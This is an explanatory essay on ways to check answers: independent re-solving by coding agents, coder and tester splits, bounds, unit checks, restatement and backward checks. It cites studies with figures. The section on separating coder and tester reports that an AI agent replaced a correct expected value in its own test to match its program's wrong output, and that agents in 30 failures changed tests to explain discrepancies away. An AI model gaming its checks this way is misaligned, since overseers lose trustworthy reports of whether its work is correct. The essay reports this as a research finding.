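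Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to shared readings of ambiguous passages, similar designs and similar reasoning.

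Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 trial cases, and each of these programs ran on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

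Most of the faulty programs misapplied the same formula. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles but not for flat ones. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that uses the second circle would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

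Using different languages or agents did not prevent programs from sharing failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Even so, when Ron and colleagues took the majority result in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. However, one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so voting worked mainly by overruling that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their three members made the same mistake.

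### Separating the coder from the tester

Someone who writes both a program and its tests has to work out the expected results twice. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied what happens when one AI agent does both. Their 17 tasks involved finite-element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Six models made 1,020 attempts with tools that let them run and revise their code. In 249 of these, the submitted program failed the independent evaluation.

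In 71 of the 249 failures (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the program. In one case, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, misinterpreted a property of a material that hardens as it deforms. It used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

Solving the problem again also doesn't help if the person or agent comparing the answers has already decided which one to believe. In another task, Kimi K3 had a correct expected value for the stress. When its program's output conflicted with that value, the agent replaced the value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. In 30 of the failures, the agent similarly changed a test, or its reading of the result, to explain away a discrepancy.

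The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the classification. Three of them agreed on the full set of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest. Two other weaknesses were more common than shared errors. In 73.1% of the failures the agent had tested too few kinds of case, and in 70.3% it had relied on checks too general to confirm the numbers.

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two agents. The coder wrote the program. The tester received the same task description and wrote its own tests. It could run the program but not read the source code. The tester sent the coder written feedback naming the failed tests, and only the tester could approve a submission. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared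 with 84.7% when the roles were reversed.

One of the reversed runs shows how the tester helped. Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly, and Fable might well have submitted it. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing the structure, and several of these tests failed. A later test moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. The interior point should have moved with them, but the program put it in the wrong place. Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative, and the corrected program passed the independent evaluation.

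It is unclear how much of the improvement came from independence. The pairs combined two strong models, repeated feedback and a tester that could not see the code. When each model wrote its program in a single response, without being able to run any code, the chance of three successes was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The best single agent with tools, which used Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%. A fairer test would give one agent the same total computing as the pair. The two agents in each pair also worked from the same task description, so a passage that misled one could have misled the other. Hamdi and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory.

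## Bounds, plausibility and unit checks

Re-solving a problem takes as much work as solving it, and the second solver may repeat the first one's mistake. Some checks take less work and test only for a property that every right answer must have. A sanity bound restricts the answer to a range, a sign or a kind of number. For example, a van cannot burn a negative number of litres, and nobody can hire a third of a bus. A unit check tests whether both sides of each equation have the same units. Either check can show that an answer is wrong without anyone re-solving the problem, but passing both does not prove the answer right.

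A bound check accepts an answer that satisfies the bound and rejects one that does not, so it catches an error only if the wrong answer violates the bound. If someone made a mistake in deriving the bound, the right answer may violate it, and the check will then reject that answer.

### A range for the cost of the trip

The van uses less fuel coming back than going out, so the whole trip must cost more than the outward leg alone and less than twice as much. The outward leg takes 19.31 litres and costs £28.97, which puts the total between £28.97 and £57.94. The right answer, £50.69, is within this range. Two of the four wrong costs are outside it, £25.35 (from taking 150 miles as the round trip) and £79.21 (from dividing the distance by 8). The other two are inside it, so this check misses them: £31.50 (from using miles as kilometres) and £36.21 (from reading "25% less" as "25% of").

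Rough figures work almost as well. A mile is between 1.5 and 2 km, so each leg is 225 to 300 km and would take 18 to 24 litres at the outward rate. The whole trip needs between one and two times that much fuel, which is 18 to 48 litres, or £27 to £72. This wider range still rejects the same two answers, and most people could work it out in their heads.

A narrower range catches more errors. With a saving of 25%, the return leg still uses more than half as much as the outward leg, so the total must be above £43.45, which rules out all four wrong costs. But a check that uses more of the problem is closer to solving it again. This one requires the checker to read "25% less" correctly, which one of the solvers failed to do.

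It also matters who works out the range. The table shows what happens when each solver calculates it from their own set-up.

| Set-up error | Cost of outward leg | Range from the same set-up | Candidate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% less" read as "25% of" | £28.97 | £28.97 to £57.94 | £36.21 |
| 150 miles taken as the round trip | £14.48 | £14.48 to £28.97 | £25.35 |
| Miles used as kilometres | £18.00 | £18.00 to £36.00 | £31.50 |
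| Distance divided by 8 | £45.26 | £45.26 to £90.53 | £79.21 |

Each wrong answer falls within the range calculated from the same mistake. The range runs from one to two times the cost of the outward leg, and each candidate is either 1.25 or 1.75 times that cost. An error in the distance, the unit or the formula therefore changes the candidate and the range by the same factor. The solver who took 150 miles as the round trip would reject the right answer, £50.69, because it is far above their upper limit of £28.97.

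Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that anyone who evaluates an equation needs an expectation formed independently of it. For the van, the expectation could come from a driver who made the same run last month and paid about £50.

Expectations from experience can also be wrong. In one of Hofmann and colleagues' examples, two cables hold up a 5 kg street light, which weighs about 49 newtons. If the cables are nearly horizontal, at 75° from the vertical, each pulls with about 95 newtons, because most of the pull is sideways and only a small part holds the lamp up. A checker might assume that neither cable can pull with more force than the lamp's weight, since they share the load, and so reject the right answer.

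### Whole numbers and totals

The best-known example of a missing sanity check comes from a 1982 test that asked American 13-year-olds how many buses 1,128 soldiers need if each bus holds 36. *A Teacher in the Trenches of the Nation's Math Wars* (Rothstein, 2000) reports that 70% did the long division correctly, but few gave the right answer, 32, and more answered "31, remainder 12". If everyone who answered 32 had divided correctly, they made up less than half of that 70%, or under 35% of all the pupils.

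Repeating the division always gives 31, remainder 12. These pupils made a set-up error because they took the result of the division as the answer to the question. Checking that the answer is a whole number rules out "31, remainder 12" but not 31. To reject 31, a pupil has to notice that 31 buses hold only 1,116 soldiers, leaving 12 behind.

A whole-number answer can also be wrong. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) quotes a classic problem about how many 1-metre planks Steve can get from four 2.5-metre planks. Dividing the total length by 1 metre gives 10. This is a positive whole number and is consistent with the total length, which only rules out answers above 10. The right answer is 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut.

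Checking a total helps when the parts of a calculation must add up to a number given in the problem. This check would have caught the Emirati Arabic answer that charged for 31 glasses when the customer wanted 16. But it does not catch an error that affects both sides of the comparison equally, which is why the Ottawa fuel reading on Flight 143 matched the crew's expectation.

Someone who is good at arithmetic may still not make these checks. Schoenfeld (2007), in *What is Mathematical Proficiency and How Can It Be Assessed?*, reports on 16,420 pupils who took a skills test and a broader test that included concepts and problem solving. About a third of those proficient on the skills test were not proficient on the broader one. Schoenfeld and his assistants also filmed hundreds of people solving problems. In more than half of the sessions, the solvers quickly chose an approach and kept to it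 without checking whether it was helping. In one session, two students spent their time calculating an area and could not say afterwards why they wanted it, although they knew enough to solve the problem.

### Changing a number in the problem

Another kind of bound concerns how the answer should behave when one of the given numbers changes. The checker picks a case with a known answer and runs the solver's set-up on it. Physicists often choose an extreme or especially simple case. Hofmann and colleagues give the formula for the acceleration of an object sliding down a slope at angle α with friction μ:

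*a* = *g*(sin α − μ cos α)

At 90° the slope is vertical and nothing presses the object against it, so the object should fall freely. The formula correctly gives *a* = *g*. An angle of 27° would be a poor test because nobody knows the acceleration there without the formula or a measurement.

If the van's fuel saving on the way back were 0% instead of 25%, the two legs would use the same amount of fuel and the trip would cost £57.94. The solver who read "25% less" as "25% of" multiplies the outward fuel by the percentage, so at 0% the return leg costs nothing and the total is £28.97. This difference exposes an error that checking the total against the range from £28.97 to £57.94 did not catch.

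Doubling the consumption to 16 litres per 100 km should double the cost, but if the solver divides by the consumption, the cost halves from £79.21 to £39.60.

Changing a number does not expose the other two errors, because each makes the cost too low by a fixed proportion. The cost still doubles, as it should, when the distance, the consumption or the price doubles.

Unlike recomputation, a limiting-case check applies the set-up to a different problem whose answer the checker already knows. Finding a suitable case takes some judgement. In a small survey by Hofmann and colleagues, 31 physicists at one university considered limiting cases harder for students than checking units.

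### Units as exponents

A unit check uses simple arithmetic. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, describe each quantity by a list of exponents, one for each base dimension, such as length, mass or time. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are 1 for length and −1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Two quantities can be equal, or be meaningfully added, only if their lists are identical.

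The same method works for the van with the kilometre, the litre and the pound sterling as base units:

| Quantity | Kilometre | Litre | Pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption, in litres per 100 km | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Price per litre | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Distance × consumption × price | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance ÷ consumption × price | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Multiplying the distance by the consumption and the price gives pounds, as it should. Dividing kilometres by litres per 100 km gives square kilometres per litre instead of litres. Multiplying that by the price gives square kilometres times pounds per square litre, so £79.21 fails the unit check.

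This works only if the 8 keeps the unit it has in the problem. A solver who believes that the van does 8 kilometres to the litre may label the 8 that way. Dividing kilometres by kilometres per litre gives litres, so the wrong answer passes. A unit check compares the solver's labels only with one another, so somebody still has to compare them with the problem.

Whether the check catches the miles error also depends on the labels. Miles and kilometres are both lengths, so a check that records only dimensions misses the error. If the check keeps the unit names, multiplying 150 miles by 8 litres per 100 km leaves "miles per kilometre" uncancelled, which shows that a conversion is missing. If the solver wrote 150 without a unit, or wrote "150 km", nothing is left over and £31.50 passes.

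NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter this way in 1999. According to Habera and Zilian, the ground software produced figures in pound-force-seconds, while the navigation system expected newton-seconds. Both units measure the same kind of quantity, so a dimensional check would have missed the error. The spacecraft, which cost 125 million dollars, entered the Martian atmosphere at the wrong angle.

Checking units can also expose a wrong answer whose size is plausible. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a 1980 French study in which children were told there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Of the first- and second-graders, 78% combined the numbers into an answer, such as 36. That is a reasonable age for a captain, but the sum counts animals rather than years.

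A unit check cannot catch the error of computing "25% of" instead of "25% less", because the factors 0.25 and 0.75 are both pure numbers. It also cannot catch the error of taking 150 miles as the round trip, because both readings give a distance in miles. The table compares the three checks on the four wrong answers, assuming that whoever applies them has read the problem correctly.

| Set-up error | Cost | Range of £28.97 to £57.94 | Units as given in the problem | Changed number |
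|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25% less" read as "25% of" | £36.21 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 150 miles taken as the round trip | £25.35 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Miles used as kilometres | £31.50 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Distance divided by 8 | £79.21 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

### Why matching units are not enough

If the two sides of an equation have different units, the equation must be wrong. For example, if one side is in metres and the other in seconds, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the first side by 100 and leaves the other unchanged, so the two sides cannot be equal both before and after the switch.

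A unit check is not sufficient, because a pure number can be wrong without affecting the units. A stone that falls from rest for a time *t* covers a distance of ½*gt*², where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. In two seconds it falls 19.6 metres. A solver who leaves out the ½ gets 39.2 metres, and the units still agree, since metres per second squared times seconds squared gives metres. Checking a limiting case does not help either, because both versions give zero at the start and four times the distance when the time doubles.

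A bound on size can catch a missing factor if the factor is large enough. Hofmann and colleagues calculate the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance by spreading the Sun's power over a sphere, and get about 1,400 watts per square metre. They compare this with everyday experience, in which the midday Sun delivers about 1,000 watts to a square metre, roughly the power a toaster uses. A solver who forgot the factor of 4π in the area of the sphere would get almost 18,000 watts per square metre, which is clearly too much. But the comparison is probably too rough to catch an error of a factor of two.

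A formula can pass a unit check and still be wrong in more than a constant factor. Habera and Zilian consider the drag on a sphere moving through a fluid, which depends on the sphere's diameter and speed and on the fluid's density and viscosity. These five quantities form two independent combinations that have no units. One is the drag divided by density × speed² × diameter², and the other is the Reynolds number, density × speed × diameter ÷ viscosity. Any formula that relates the two passes a unit check, including one in which viscosity has no effect on the drag.

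The right formula therefore has to come from somewhere else. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) built a system in which a language model reads a description of a physical problem and plans the analysis, while separate programs do the mathematics. It checks dimensions using a library of 247 physical quantities compiled from the literature. In a problem about a generator that uses a magnetic field and a conducting fluid, the units allowed two independent combinations of six quantities. The system needed data from 483 simulations to find that the magnetic field and the fluid's electrical resistance hardly affected the flow speed over the range studied.

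A library like this protects against a solver misremembering the units of viscosity, but it doesn't show whether the 150 in a particular word problem is in miles.

### Checking units by program

A program can check units by treating a calculation as a tree, with the given numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever branches meet. It starts from the units of the given numbers and works towards the final result, adding the units' exponents at each multiplication and subtracting them at each division. Wherever the calculation adds or compares two quantities, the program checks that their units match.

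The van example shows why the program also needs the unit of the answer. When the solver wrongly divides by the consumption, both legs come out in square kilometres per litre. Their units match, so the program adds them without reporting an error. It can reject the calculation only at the end, if someone has specified that the result should be in pounds.

Many programming languages have tools for this. Habera and Zilian mention Pint, which attaches units to numbers in Python, and Boost.Units, which checks dimensions in C++ before the program runs. Besides detecting unit errors, Pint converts units, so a solver who enters 150 miles and 8 litres per 100 km can get the outward fuel as 19.31 litres without having to remember the conversion factor.

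Habera and Zilian wrote a tool for engineers who simulate physical systems, because the language those engineers use for their equations does not record units. The engineer declares a reference quantity for each variable, such as 1 volt or 1 metre, and the program carries these units through the equations. It does not handle rates of change over time, so the engineer must enter the time scale by hand. Like Pint, the program takes the declared units as given, so someone who declares the van's distance in kilometres will get a consistent calculation and the wrong cost.

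### Plausibility checks by language models

Language models contain a great deal of information about what is plausible, but their answers do not always reflect it. Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and graded the answers by hand. The strongest models made almost no mistakes on standard problems. The study also included 39 classic problems, most of which require thinking about the real situation, like the planks, or make no sense, like the captain's age. The share of acceptable answers to these rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5.

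Some answers violated an obvious bound. GPT-4.1 calculated that a girl had −3 peaches, noted that this was unusual, and continued. Another model, o3, calculated a farm worker's savings over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, more than 22 years, and answered $324,775. In a different problem, o3 did use common sense, predicting that Christmas card sales would fall to about zero after December.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their instructions said only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. Strohmaier and colleagues think it very likely that asking for such checks would improve the results. The harvest answer was also set up correctly for the problem as stated, since the 1,181 weeks were in the question. An implausible result can come from a faulty problem rather than a faulty solution. In a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, a widely used collection, the researchers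 found 9 that made no sense and 17 with an unrealistic context. A critic that rejected every implausible answer would reject some that match the answer key.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested a model that was told to check its work. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved each problem and then received its own solution with a request to run at least two checks suited to that answer. The suggestions included checking units, checking bounds, rebuilding the equations and solving by another route. The model was to keep its answer if every check passed and repair it otherwise.

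Dip and colleagues list the failures that each kind of check typically catches:

- A check of unit and scale catches hours given as minutes, or a percentage given where the question wants an absolute change.
- A check of constraints, which goes through the conditions in the problem one by one, catches a forgotten coupon, tax or comparison.
- Rebuilding the equations catches a missing operation, a wrong multiplier, or a total given in place of a remainder.

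In the van problem, a constraint check would catch a solver who ignored the saving on the way back, but it might well miss one who read "25% less" as "25% of", because that solver did use the condition.

The experiment measured only the combined effect of all the checks. The table separates the solutions the model finished from those it had not finished when it reached its length limit. The school problems come from GSM8K and the competition problems from MATH500.

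| Solutions | Number | Right before checking | Right after checking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, finished | 1,281 | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| School problems, cut off | 38 | 15.8% | 52.6% |
| Competition problems, finished | 273 | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Competition problems, cut off | 227 | 11.9% | 48.7% |

Checking helped a lot when the first solution was unfinished, probably because the model got more room to complete it. Among the finished solutions to school problems, checking caused a net loss of about 14 right answers. This cancelled the 14 gained from the unfinished ones, so overall accuracy stayed at 93.4%. On a set of common-sense questions, where checking units and equations is of little use, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%.

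Dip and colleagues read through the attempts and found that the model sometimes replaced a right answer after inventing an error or reinterpreting the problem. In other cases the solution and the check shared the same misconception, and further checks did not help. Both can happen when a model works out its own bounds. Similarly, a solver who misreads the van's 150 miles will accept £25.35 and reject £50.69. A model can also choose checks too general to test the numbers, as the coding agents in Hamdi and colleagues' study did in most of their failed runs.

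To limit the damage, Dip and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to predict when checking would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It sent only 3% of the school problems for checking, mostly unfinished ones. Accuracy rose to 94.5%, and the checks changed no right answers to wrong ones. But giving the model twice as much room for its first solution produced the same accuracy without checking. The finished competition solutions contained only about five wrong answers, so these results provide little evidence of how well unit checks and bounds catch set-up errors. Researchers would need to test each check separately on finished solutions with known set-up errors to find out.

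## Restating the problem and working backward from the answer

A solver who reads "25% less" as "25% of" gets £36.21 for the van's fuel, which has the right unit and falls within the plausible range of costs. To find the error, somebody has to go back to the wording of the problem. There are three common ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse:

- Rephrasing comes before solving. The solver puts the problem into other words to understand it better.
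- Restatement comes after solving. A checker reads the solution, writes down the problem that it actually solved, and compares this with the original.
- A backward check also comes after solving. The checker assumes the candidate answer, hides one of the given numbers, and works out what that number would have to be.

Rephrasing can prevent an error, but it can't test a candidate answer because there isn't one yet.

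### Rephrasing before solving

A solver might rephrase the sentence about the return trip as "coming back takes three quarters of the fuel". This means the same as the original and makes the next step easier. But someone who misreads the sentence will write "coming back takes a quarter of the fuel", and £36.21 is the right answer to that version. A later check has to use the original text, because checking against the new wording would confirm the wrong answer.

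There is little evidence on how much rephrasing helps language models. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, include results for a simpler method, which gives the model the same question twice. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 83.4% with repetition and 82.7% without it. Accuracy was lower with repetition on two of the six sets (80.0% against 84.2%, and 96.5% against 97.9%) and on a separate set of questions about dates (47.2% against 61.3%). The figures for the repeated question come from another group's paper, so some of these differences may be due to different prompts.

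### Restating the problem from the finished solution

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, had a language model restate problems in order to check its own solutions. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives the solution without the problem and writes a problem that the solution would answer.
2. It breaks the original problem and the restated one into lists of conditions.
3. It takes each condition on one list and judges whether it follows from the other list. It also judges whether the two problems ask the same question.
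4. If it finds a difference, it receives a list of the conditions it got wrong and revises the solution. Otherwise the answer stands.

In one example, Kelly has 22 games and wants to know how many to buy so that she will have 140. ChatGPT answered 140. When it reconstructed the problem from this solution, it described a girl who wants 140 more games than she has now. After feedback that this condition doesn't follow from the original problem, the model gave the right answer, 118.

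Restatement is particularly useful for catching omissions, which are hard to notice in a line-by-line check. If a solver forgets the van's return trip and answers £28.97, the restated problem will have the van driving to the depot and staying there.

The restated problem has to be compared with the original in detail. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and splits the eggs into groups of 3. The restated problem put all the items into groups of 3. When the model compared the two texts as wholes, it classified them as essentially the same, but when it compared them condition by condition, it identified that only the eggs should be grouped.

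The method raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points on seven sets of problems. On the school problems in GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 79.0% with no check to 82.0%. When the model compared whole texts instead, accuracy on these problems fell to 74.2%, so that comparison must have turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand and recorded whether the method found the cause.

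| Cause of the wrong answer | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 1 |
| Invented or altered a condition | 16 | 15 |
| Misread the question | 5 | 3 |
| Other, including errors in computation and logic | 0 | 55 |

The method found 26 of the 45 set-up errors in the first three rows and none of the 55 other errors. Recomputation has roughly the opposite strengths, so the two should work well together. Some of the 55 may also have been set-up errors, since a solver can use every condition correctly and still choose the wrong formula.

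ChatGPT had more trouble finding the mismatch than correcting it. It reached 94.6% on the school problems when the researchers themselves wrote feedback explaining each misreading, but 86.3% when they told it only that its answer was wrong.

A restatement can miss an error if the solution repeats the problem's wording. Suppose the van solution contains the line "The return leg takes 25% less fuel: 19.31 × 0.25 = 4.83 litres." A checker who restates the words will write "25% less", which matches the problem. To catch the error, the checker has to restate the calculation, in which the return leg takes a quarter of the fuel.

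The restatement can also be wrong. In one problem, Danny found 71 bottle caps and 24 wrappers at the park and now has 28 caps and 16 wrappers. The question is how many more caps than wrappers he has now, and the answer is 12. The model added the caps together and the wrappers together, and answered 99 − 40 = 59. Its restated problem swapped the numbers, so that Danny found 28 caps and 16 wrappers and now has 71 and 24. The answer to that problem is 47, so the restatement matched neither the original problem nor the one the model had solved.

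### Hiding a given number and recovering it

To check £36.21 backward, the checker can replace the 25 in the van problem with *x*, so that the van returns "using *x*% less fuel than on the way out". At £1.50 a litre, £36.21 buys 24.14 litres. The outward leg uses 19.31 of them, leaving 4.83 for the return. That is 75% less than 19.31, so *x* is 75. The problem gives 25, so £36.21 is wrong.

This works only if the checker now reads "less" correctly. A checker who again takes "*x*% less" to mean "*x*% of" will find that 4.83 is 25% of 19.31, recover 25, and accept the wrong answer.

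The same thing happens with £31.50, which buys 21 litres, 12 of them for the outward leg. At 8 litres per 100 km, 12 litres take the van 150 km, or about 93 miles. The problem gives 150 miles, so the check exposes the error. But if the checker also forgets to convert kilometres to miles, they get 150 and accept the answer. The table shows both outcomes for each of the four wrong answers.

| Candidate answer | Problem that the solution actually solved | Hidden number | Recovered with the text read correctly | Recovered with the same mistake |
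|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36.21 | The return takes a quarter of the outward fuel | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| £25.35 | The depot is 75 miles away | 150 miles | 75 miles | 150 miles |
| £31.50 | The depot is 150 km away | 150 miles | 93 miles | 150 miles |
| £79.21 | The van does 8 km to the litre | 8 litres per 100 km | 12.5 litres per 100 km | 8 litres per 100 km |

The recovered number can also help explain the mistake. A van that uses 12.5 litres per 100 km travels 8 km per litre, which is how the last solver read the 8.

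A backward check can reject a right answer if it requires an exact match. A checker working back from £50.69 gets 149.99 miles rather than 150, because the cost was rounded to the nearest penny. Rounding matters more in the problem about 1,128 soldiers and buses that hold 36. The right answer, 32 buses, fits any number of soldiers from 1,117 to 1,152, so a checker can't recover 1,128 from it, but can recover it exactly from the common wrong answer, "31, remainder 12".

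If each value of the hidden number leads to a different answer, a backward check is logically equivalent to re-solving. Let *f* be the checker's reading of the problem, which turns a given number *v* into an answer *f*(*v*). The checker hides *v* and looks for the number that *f* turns into the candidate answer *a*. The checker recovers *v* exactly when *f*(*v*) = *a*, which is also when re-solving with the same reading produces *a*. Working backward can therefore find more errors than re-solving only if it changes how the checker reads the text or makes the calculation easier.

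### Substituting into the equation or into the text

Pupils often learn to check an answer by putting it back into their equation. The solver who got £36.21 had the equation

cost = 1.50 × 19.31 × (1 + 0.25)

The right-hand side comes to £36.21, so the answer fits. This is only recomputation, so any answer obtained without an arithmetic slip will pass.

The solver could instead put the answer back into the original sentence. If the trip costs £36.21, the van uses 19.31 litres going out and 4.83 coming back. But the return should take 25% less than 19.31 litres, which is 14.48, so £36.21 doesn't fit the sentence.

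Jiang and colleagues give an example in which substituting into the text is much easier than solving the problem. The sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69, and the problem is to find the smallest. The answer is 21, but a model gave 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16. A solver could get 23 by writing 3*n* = 69, which finds the middle number. Putting 23 back into that equation gives 69. But if 23 is the smallest number, the others are 25 and 27, and the sum is 75.

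### Choosing among several candidate answers

The first backward checks for language models chose among several answers to the same problem. In 2022 Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, sampled five answers from a model and checked each as follows:

1. The model combines the question and the candidate answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
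2. A program replaces one number in the problem with X, and the model works out X from the statement and the remaining conditions. It does this ten times.
3. The program repeats this for each number in the problem and counts how often the model recovers the hidden number.

The candidate with the highest count wins. In the apple example, Jackie has 10 apples, and the candidates are 18 and 2. The model recovered the 10 once from the answer 18 and four times from the answer 2, so it chose 2.

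The method raised the accuracy of one GPT-3.5 model on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. But choosing the most common answer from many attempts gave 78.0% without the backward check and 78.3% with it. On the 601 school problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong candidates, Weng and colleagues found that the backward check picked the right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice.

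Turning the question into a statement can introduce a new error. Jiang and colleagues describe a class of 50 in which 10 students like baking, 5 like basketball and the rest like video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, and the question is how many like video games. The answer is 25. When the model rewrote the problem, it said that twice as many students like video games as basketball, where the original said music. The new text implied both 10 and 25 video game players and gave no number for music, so nobody could recover the 50 from the right answer.

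To avoid such changes, they left the question as it was, replaced a number with *x*, and added a sentence giving the candidate answer and asking for *x*. Their method, FOBAR, then combines two scores. Let *F* be the share of ordinary attempts that gave a candidate answer, and *B* its share of all the successful recoveries of hidden numbers. The method chooses the candidate with the largest value of

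√(*F* × *B*)

For the odd numbers, the wrong answer 23 had *F* = 0.6 and *B* = 0.2, which gives 0.35. The right answer 21 had *F* = 0.4 and *B* = 0.8, which gives 0.57, so the backward check overturned the majority.

Averaged over six sets of problems, this improved on majority voting by 1.8 percentage points with the weakest model, text-davinci-003, and by 0.3 points with GPT-4, from 91.6% to 91.9%. GPT-4's gain was small partly because it already solved most of the problems. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

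Both methods can only choose from answers the model has already produced. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, majority voting failed on 505 problems, and on 211 of these no attempt was right. If a model misreads a sentence every time, all its answers may be wrong. If those answers are also all the same, *F* and *B* both equal 1 and the wrong answer gets the highest possible score.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one, so *c* in the earlier agreement formula is about half of *a*. If 70% of candidate answers are right, one successful recovery raises the chance that an answer is right to about 82%, which makes recovery useful evidence but far from proof.

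### Recent systems that check in both directions

Newer systems use tools and several rounds of revision. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer against the problem's conditions first and the reasoning second. The backward stage can substitute the answer into the conditions or check whether it lies in the permitted range, without having to hide a number. The forward stage goes through the solution's main claims in order. If either stage fails, the system revises the solution or the check and tries again. It accepts an answer only after the same version has passed both stages, so any change to the solution cancels earlier passes.

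The system was tested on 170 competition problems, including those from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models produced 1,190 initial answers.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers corrected, of 647 | Right answers spoiled, of 543 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 45.6% | – | – |
| Backward check only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
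| Forward check only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

The best rival method reached 52.2%. The gains depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode rose from 22.9% to 70.6%. The forward check alone did just as well, but the backward check alone reached only 29.4%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash in reasoning mode stayed at 88.8%.

Of the 1,190 initial answers, 421 passed a check against the conditions and then a check of the reasoning at the first attempt. About 81% of these were right, compared with 45.6% of all initial answers, but roughly 80 wrong answers still passed both checks. The strongest model probably supplied many of the 421 answers, which would explain part of the difference in accuracy.

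Zou and colleagues didn't sort the corrected answers by cause of error, so it isn't clear how many contained set-up errors. Competition problems are usually worded precisely, and many errors in solving them are probably mathematical rather than misreadings. The backward stage is also only partly a fresh reading, because the component that plans the check receives only the problem and the answer, but the one that gives the verdict also receives the solution.

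In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check solutions forward and backward. The forward check tests whether each step follows from the last. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether the solution meets the problem's conditions. Both can run Python code. The trained model then chose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its choices were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the same model in reasoning mode without this training. On the school problems, where more of the difficulty is in the wording, the gap was much smaller, 93.3% against 92.2%.

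Checking in both directions worked better than either direction alone, but used more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a single review by the untrained model. Because the training and the code also contributed, the results don't show how much working backward helps by itself.

### Whether the second reading is fresh

Restatement and backward checks have an advantage over recomputation because they compare the answer with the original problem, but they still depend on the checker reading that problem correctly. A model that misread a phrase once may well misread it again, as the experiments on re-solving showed. In the van problem, the checker recovers either 75% or 25% depending on how it reads "less".

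Hiding a number might help because the checker has to answer a different question about the same sentence. But unlike re-solving, a backward check shows the checker the candidate answer, and the checker may interpret the problem to fit it. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the problem asks how much money she found. The expected answer is 1.9, in dollars, but some attempts gave 190. The answer 190 did slightly better in the backward check, with 57% of the successful recoveries, probably because the model treated it as 190 cents, from which it is easy to recover the 4 dimes. The check couldn't detect a wrong unit because the answer didn't include one, so the model could assume whichever unit fitted.

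A checker can get a fresher reading by restricting what each reader sees. The person or model who restates the problem should see the solution but not the original text. For a backward check, the reader should see the original text and the answer but not the solution. A different model could do the second reading, though it might share the first one's misreadings.

### Right answers that fail the check

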